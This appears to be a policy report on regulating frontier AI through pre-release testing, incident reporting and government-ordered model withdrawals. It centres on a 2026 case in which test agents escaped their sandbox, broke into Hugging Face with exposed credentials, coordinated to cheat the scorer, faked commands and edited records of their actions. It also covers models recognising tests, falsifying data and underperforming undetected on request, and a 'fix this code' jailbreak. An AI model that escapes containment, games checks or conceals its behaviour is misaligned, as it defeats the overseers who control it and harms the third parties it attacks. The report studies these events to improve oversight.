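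OpenAI was firmer about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it announced a delay after its own researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

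Opponents of mandatory testing can fairly cite OpenAI's decision as evidence that companies will hold back their own products. A company's researchers also know far more about its model than an outside tester with three days of access. But OpenAI announced the decision at a time of heavy public pressure, the day before AI executives were due at the White House, and could have reversed it without asking anyone. Companies also don't always heed internal warnings. Duball cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity while executives wanted faster testing.

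### How far to trust a good result

A few days are too short to find rare failures. OpenAI estimated how often Astra would seriously overstep its instructions by replaying 54,218 tasks from its own employees. Its monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063 percent. Suppose that an outside tester had run 1,000 such tasks. The chance of seeing no serious violation at all would have been

(1 − 34/54,218)^1,000 ≈ 0.53

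so the tester would more likely than not have reported a clean record. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation requires about 4,800 tasks. This matters because a model in wide use may do millions of tasks a day, and a failure rate of 0.063 percent would then mean more than 600 violations for every million. (The real rate among customers may be higher or lower, since they use the model differently from OpenAI's engineers.)

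Extra testing time is less useful if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

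Test awareness can also make a bad result hard to interpret. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes noticed mistakes in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it had worked out that they were fake, the result is less worrying. But AISI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection.

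A model that hides what it can do is a worse problem for a tester. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. There is no evidence that it does this without being told to, but a licensing office that relied on low scores in dangerous subjects would still need another way to check them, such as fine-tuning the model to bring out its full ability.

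After the launch, on 9 September, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra will be reliable in other settings. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that some of the behavior OpenAI presents as better alignment might instead be a warning sign.

The developer's choice of testers creates a different weakness. OpenAI invites its outside testers, decides how long they have, and writes the public summary of most of their work. It describes long-standing relationships with the four private red teams, which help the teams learn its systems but also give them a reason to want the next contract. OpenAI also decides what counts as a failure. A jailbreak met its criteria only if it got past OpenAI's policies and left the model's abilities largely intact, so finding no such jailbreak doesn't rule out ones that got past the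 policies but substantially weakened the model. But the card includes findings from AISI and Apollo that are unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that outsiders can keep some independence even when they depend on the developer for access.

Government testers do not depend on developers for business, but there may be too few of them. The June order told officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists, and Levi and colleagues warn developers that developers' staff may need security clearances to take part. The number of testers a government needs depends heavily on which models the rules cover. GovAI forecasts that a threshold that moves with the frontier would cover roughly 15 new models a year. If each test took 30 days, one or two models would be under test at any time. A rule that covered 100 models a year would keep about eight under test, and some would probably be tested only superficially.

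### Models at work before anyone outside tests them

Developers often begin using a model internally weeks or months before its pre-release test. OpenAI used Astra internally before launch and says that the experience shaped the safeguards it launched with. Customers benefited from those lessons, but during that internal use nobody outside the company had a right to check what the model was doing.

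The Hugging Face break-in shows that this gap is dangerous. It happened during an evaluation inside OpenAI, so a rule requiring an outside test before release would not have prevented it. More testing can increase this kind of risk, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Any law that requires tests should also set conditions for running them, such as isolation from the internet and someone with the authority to stop the test.

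The June order does little about internal use. A developer may ask officials about a model in development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release, so they don't apply to a model that stays inside the company. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban also applies to deployment, and appears to leave a developer free to use a model internally first.

OpenAI now requires an alignment test before anyone uses an Astra-class model internally, then a period of restricted use, before it makes the model more widely available to its staff as a coding agent. A better law could start at that last step by requiring an outside evaluator to check the results. No outsider could examine every version of a model that a developer produces during training, but a company gives a new model to its whole engineering staff only a few times a year. The evaluator would also have more time, since the public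 release would usually still be weeks away.

### Should testing be mandatory?

A voluntary system gives the most information about the companies with the least to hide, because a developer that fears a bad result can decline to take part, offer too little time or choose a friendlier tester. This is the strongest argument for mandatory testing, and evidence from 2026 supports it. AISI found behavior in Astra that OpenAI's own similar test had missed, but AISI was able to test the model only because OpenAI had invited it.

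The companies disagree about how to regulate frontier models. According to Gao, Anthropic supports mandatory tests and independent evaluation, and would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI wants Congress to set a national standard that replaces state laws. Google proposes an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves. These positions partly reflect the companies' interests, since Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains a model and Meta has long published open weights.

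The most obvious drawback of testing before release is delay. If leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, as AISI estimated in July, a 30-day review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of the time in which defenders could use the better model before attackers have something similar. But developers can train the next model during the review, so a country loses much less of its technical lead than it would by pausing training. Testers can also begin with a nearly finished version, as Apollo did, and then check whether the final one behaves differently. Trusted partners could use the model defensively during the test if lawmakers dropped the order's rule that the government gets access first.

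Opponents also warn that a government test could give false assurance. The public would trust it more than a company's own test, and customers might take it as proof of safety. Apollo's caution about its own results shows why that could be a mistake. Any scheme that awards a certificate carries this risk, but the risk is smaller if the law treats finding a dangerous capability differently from failing to find one. If a tester shows that a model can break into a hardened browser, the limits of testing don't cast doubt on that result, whereas a failure to show it may reflect only a lack of time or skill. A test can therefore justify a restriction more easily than it can justify confidence, and the published report should state what the tester did not have time to try.

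Compulsory tests, like training licenses, could also favor incumbents, because a start-up might struggle to obtain clearances or survive a long wait. For example, only the companies that saw the White House's secret framework could prepare for it. Most of this harm comes from how the administration has run its review. A law could set a deadline, require the government to publish the procedure and pay for its own tests, and exempt models that are clearly less capable than ones already on sale. These measures would reduce the disadvantage for small developers but not remove it.

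Trump raised a more basic doubt after the September meeting, when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Testers with three days and no inside knowledge do face this difficulty, but it is a poor argument against testing because the law could give them more time, access to the model's reasoning and versions without safeguards, as OpenAI gave to some of its own evaluators.

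Whether the tester should also be able to block a release depends on how clear the evidence would be. Lawmakers could set the consequences of some findings in advance. For example, if a tester repeatedly got a model with all its safeguards on to produce working attacks on hardened systems, the law could require the developer to fix the weakness and pass a second test before launch. The findings about Astra were more ambiguous. AISI did not yet know whether the model would attack real targets, so a veto would have forced it either to block a useful model without clear evidence or to approve one it had doubts about. A right to finish its experiments before the launch would probably have helped AISI more than a veto.

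## What must be reported when something goes wrong, to whom and how fast?

California has required frontier developers to report their most serious incidents to the state since 1 January 2026. New York will start on 1 January 2027, and the EU already has a similar duty for models with systemic risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and a California official concluded that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report it. The law counts very few events as incidents, so the length of its reporting deadline made no difference in this case.

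### The parts of a reporting duty

Suppose again that a customer has used Heron to break into a hospital's network. The developer has to work out whether the break-in counts as an incident, when the reporting period began, how long it lasts, who should receive the report and what to put in it. Lawmakers must also decide who may read the report, what the public is told, and what happens to a company that fails to report.

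| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | When it learns that its model was involved |
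| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | The same | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role, response, root cause |
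| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Publication | Yearly anonymized summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymized summary from 2028 | Reports are confidential |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU column combines Article 55 of the AI Act with the code of practice. Article 55 requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about serious incidents, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. The code adds deadlines for companies that sign it, including the two-day and five-day limits described in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also requires these companies to look for incidents in press reports, research papers and public databases,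 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company that lacks some facts at first must say so and report what it knows.

New York's shorter deadline was a late compromise. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and wanted to require reports only for incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators negotiated the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

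The penalties differ more than the deadlines do. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $150 million in the EU. California's bill originally allowed up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York use the same definition. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

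- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, in a way that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

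The last kind requires no injury, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Read literally, this means that if a foreign government steals a developer's weights, the developer need not report the theft unless someone gets hurt. By then, the best opportunity to warn other developers and prepare defenses has passed. The California legislature chose this deliberately. The Assembly's analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The EU's code is better on this point because its five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches also covers the theft of weights.

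### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test and tried to seal the test environment off from the internet.

The agents got out through an unknown flaw in a shared piece of software. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company, but they then found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI's technical report says the agents obtained administrator-level access to parts of those systems and copied four private code repositories.

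OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, accounted for roughly 5 percent.

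| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
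| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI, at first with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports |

OpenAI therefore told the victim, Hugging Face, nine days after the break-in began, on the same day it found the connection. By then Hugging Face had detected the intruders and shut them out on its own, according to KQED. OpenAI's account of its initial response does not mention notifying any government.

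### Whether OpenAI had to report it

| Rule | Was the break-in reportable? | Deadline if it was |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state says no, though the point is arguable | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | Same definition, but not yet in force | 23 July |
| EU Code | Probably, because of GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July |
| House bill of June 2026 | Depends on thresholds that officials would set | 27 July |

Three of California's four kinds of incident do not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each of its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and conclude that each is uncertain and that all of them must be met.

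In July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was unclear whether the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. METR and Redwood have since supplied evidence on both sides. In more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents deliberately made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. They also tried to edit records of their actions. But they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Fooling the scorer could count as deceiving OpenAI, because the scorer was part of OpenAI's own test, though a company that did not want to report could argue that it doesn't.

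The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to test whether agents could solve hacking problems inside a closed environment and did not ask them to escape or attack a real company. A broader exception would have excluded the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, cites the break-in as an example of the danger but would require reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The sponsors' draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

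Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet, since the actual harm was small. The case for it is stronger than they allow. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents both carried out such an attack and evaded control. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several. A government worried about catastrophic cyberattacks would want this sort of evidence.

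California officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the news site Mission Local reported. He spoke more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their evidence of tampering with records. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law is not meant to cover all security incidents at AI companies. But the company's own models carried out this attack, which makes it different from incidents the law can reasonably exclude, such as a stolen laptop or a leaked customer list.

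New York's law would raise the same doubts, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped. Under the EU's code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt and it happens during a test. But the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never for sale. However, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent also ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, it would have been hard to argue that the duty did not apply. The Commission could not have enforced the duty at the time, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

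No federal law required a report either. Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), it would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department would decide which models and events to cover after consulting developers, so the duty could be broader than California's or just as narrow. Federal reports could also replace state ones, because both state laws allow officials to accept a federal report if the federal standard is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy.

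OpenAI's public statement came before all four deadlines in the table. The company deserves credit for that, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating who was behind it. A developer would have less reason to come forward if the victim had not noticed the attack.

### The record since January 2026

California has not published the number of reports it has received. The California Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first summary by 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. No penalty for failing to report appears to have been made public. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

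The incidents that companies disclosed themselves suggest that the definition is at least part of the explanation. Anthropic and Meta said in the summer that their own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 covered none of these cases, according to Mission Local. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehavior across all the major AI companies, though many were less serious.

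OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, likewise concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state may therefore have an unusual opportunity to broaden the reporting duty with the support of a company that must comply with it.

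### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI had several in the two months before the attack. An agent tried and failed to get online on 8 May, and others succeeded on 26 May. In late June, agents took over an internal system and kept control of it for more than a week.

If the law had required a report within 72 hours whenever a model got past the barriers meant to contain it, the report on the 5 July alert would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report alone would not have stopped them, because OpenAI had already shut down the compromised system and repaired the flaw, and the agents found another. But someone senior would have had to explain in writing what the agents had been doing. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the message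 board at the time.

Aircraft operators in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of certain events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if no one is hurt. NASA also runs a voluntary system in which pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes and close calls. It has collected more than two million reports since 1976 and now receives about 100,000 a year.

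AI companies could not copy this system exactly. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and the models change within months, so officials would have less data in which to find patterns, and the data would go out of date sooner. Even so, one company's near miss can help others straight away. OpenAI's agents had exploited software made by JFrog, and OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws they had found. JFrog's next release notes listed eight flaws that it credited OpenAI with finding, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Every other company that used the software could then protect itself.

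The main objection to near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many reports. European data protection authorities, which must be told of most personal data breaches, received an average of 363 notifications a day in the year to January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. If developers had to report every faked command, the ExploitGym test alone would have produced more than 96 reports in a week, and officials could have missed the important one.

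A good rule would therefore depend on which barrier the model crossed. Developers could report promptly when a model escapes its test environment, uses credentials that nobody gave it, or enters an outsider's system. They could list lesser attempts in a table submitted periodically. Large developers already send California a summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which could include this table. Arnold and Llerena also favor periodic reports, partly because such reports do not distract staff who are still dealing with an incident.

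According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the EU's code calls for near-miss data only in a report on a serious incident to which the near misses may be connected. Such data would help investigators explain the break-in at Hugging Face afterwards, but would not have alerted them in May.

### Incidents a developer should have known about

A deadline that runs from discovery gives more time to companies with poor monitoring. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and then only because an unrelated alert led its staff to the evidence. If that alert had failed, California's 15-day reporting period might never have started.

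New York partly solves this problem. Its 72-hour reporting period starts once a developer knows facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay reporting by postponing its official conclusion. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure uses a similar test and the same deadline. But the developer must still know the facts. On 17 July OpenAI knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and that its own agents had taken over an internal system two weeks earlier. This was probably enough to justify an urgent check, but not a reasonable belief that the two were connected.

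Lawmakers could go further and count the reporting deadline from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. But after an attack, every ignored alert looks like an obvious warning, and companies that expect to be judged in hindsight will report anything unusual. The EU's approach is more practical because it makes monitoring a separate duty. Regulators can then penalize a company for failing to monitor without having to decide when it should have recognized the incident.

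### A fast report and a correct one

OpenAI's early account of the incident was incomplete and in one respect misleading. OpenAI's (2026) first statement, on 21 July, described the agents as seeking solutions to the test. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make their cheating look legitimate. The difference matters for prevention because a company that thinks its agents wanted the answers will hide the answers better, which would not have removed the main motive. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

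No one could have established all this in 72 hours, but Hugging Face and other possible victims could not wait five weeks. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive deals with this by requiring important companies to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. The Code of Practice also requires updates. If OpenAI had treated the incident as resolved on 29 July, when it shut down the last related version of the research model, its final report under the Code would have been due by 27 September.

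California and New York let a developer amend its report but do not require it to. OpenAI could have met California's requirements by submitting one paragraph on 4 August and never correcting it. In fact it published 37 pages, and METR and Redwood published 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). But OpenAI decided what these reports would cover. It limited the outside investigators almost entirely to the events of 7 to 13 July, and excluded the questions of how well its safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

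A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued on the forum LessWrong that the law should require access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after sufficiently severe incidents. The board chooses its own questions when it investigates a crash. An equivalent for AI could have examined why staff let the test continue on 27 June, a question METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. A reporting duty is more useful if someone has the power to ask follow-up questions, which is why Arnold and Llerena propose investigative powers.

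### Protection for companies that report

Companies will be reluctant to report if their reports become evidence against them. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, and in September California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

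The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code, states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This is reassuring but gives no immunity. American aviation offers more protection. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA's system within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

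That limit would also suit AI. A developer that promptly reports a near miss could be protected from fines for the lapse it describes, since nobody has lost anything and others can learn from it. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, full immunity would leave the victim to pay for the developer's mistake. Lawmakers could instead keep the report out of court but let the victim sue on other evidence, which is roughly the approach of the 2022 federal law on cyberattacks. Neither protection should cover a company that hides an incident until a journalist finds it.

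### Whistleblowers

Penalties for failing to report an incident deter companies only if someone can discover the failure. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events at OpenAI show how much employees may know. One team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in May, about eight weeks before the company told anyone outside.

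SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A network engineer who noticed agents leaving a test environment might not qualify. The legislature also removed contractors from the protected group, although developers rely on outside specialists for much of their testing.

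The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers many contractors. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned of gaps in legal protection and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports. The office opened one in November 2025.

California could extend its protection to everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors and outside evaluators. Broadening the definition of an incident would also help. The present definition probably doesn't cover the near misses in May, so an employee who saw them would have had no violation of the reporting duty to report.

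### Public or confidential reports

California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, and may remove sensitive details first, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's rules are similar. Confidentiality makes sense because a report might describe an unrepaired flaw, and a company will write more frankly if its competitors cannot read the report.

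Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face incident after reading the public accounts. A confidential report to an emergency office with few AI specialists would not have prompted those questions. The yearly summaries will not make up for this, because they must combine and anonymize the incidents, and with so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it describes.

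A better arrangement would be to publish a short account of each incident once the flaw is repaired, naming the developer and the kind of failure but keeping the technical details confidential. Officials would also need to share those details with people who can use them. California's law expressly allows its officials to forward incident reports to the federal government, but has no such provision for the summaries of risks from internal use, which may contain the earliest signs of trouble. New York's law allows officials to forward both. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement.

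A company attacked by a model, and other companies that use the same vulnerable software, need the information before any regulator does. Neither state law requires the developer to warn them. OpenAI warned Hugging Face and JFrog voluntarily. A duty to give such warnings within a day of the developer linking its model to an attack would have placed no extra burden on OpenAI, and it would protect the next victim even if that victim had not yet noticed the attack.

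## Can a government order a running model withdrawn?

The United States ordered two running models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn in June 2026. Anthropic switched them off for every user in the world about five hours after it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. The department lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

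### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned launch several times and that nobody objected. The table lists the events that followed, in Eastern time. For 11 and 12 June, it relies mostly on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which drew on sources from both sides.

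| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around Fable 5's safeguards; at least five other companies also call by the next morning |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
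| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department ends the license requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

In the letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times (2026) republished.

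Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of organizations and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Four days later, a third letter removed the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

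Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique found by Amazon in over 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Some users complained that the model was more restricted in coding and refused basic questions about biology.

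Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. However, the executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory approval.

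### Why a rule about nationality shut out Americans

The letter restricted use of the two models only for foreign persons, which broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. But Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, and the order took effect at once, so the company cut off everyone.

An online service normally knows a user's email address and approximate location. The R Street Institute points out that people can disguise their location with a commercial VPN, and that even a true location does not reveal nationality. A Brazilian engineer in San Francisco counts as a foreign person, while an American on holiday in Brazil does not. Business accounts are even harder to check, because the developer may know the company's name but not which of its employees or customers are sending the questions. A mistake could expose Anthropic to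 penalties under export law.

The R Street Institute calls compliance "completely impossible" without a full shutdown, which was true on the evening of 12 June. With a few weeks' notice, however, a company could ask users for passports, as banks do, and keep serving those who proved they were American. This check would have been easier for Mythos 5, which had only a few partners. On 26 June the department approved whole organizations, including their foreign staff, so that nobody had to check each user's nationality.

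Cloud hosts carried out the shutdown on their own services. Amazon's AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the two models for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. In the notice, which the monitoring service IsDown copied, AWS said the request was meant to support compliance with the government's directive and that other models, including Opus 4.8, would keep working. Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot also lost Fable 5, and sessions already under way began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026).

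Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic alone, so the shutdown depended on the hosts' cooperation, which they gave the same evening. Amazon, which had reported the problem, had little reason to object. A host that disputed the order, or one based abroad, might have been slower, and the case does not show what the government would have done then. The model returned to Anthropic's own services before the hosts restored it.

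### Two accounts of the trigger

The fullest public version of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on 13 June that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks's account is second-hand; he described it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government.

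Anthropic gave its account on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities and which no tester had yet found. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

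Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version, and its first statement omitted that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company acknowledged this on 30 June. It added that all eight other models it had tried on the same task, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

Some support comes from outside the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes her description of it. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems. It refused, but when they wrote "fix this code" instead, it produced repairs. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand. Moussouris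 regards this as ordinary defensive work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the order, and wrote that several other models could do similar reviews.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, so her description calls for some caution, but it is specific and anyone with Amazon's report could contradict it. The government has published neither the report nor an evaluation of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that researchers from the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they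 are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of safeguards that the government considered too weak to leave in place.

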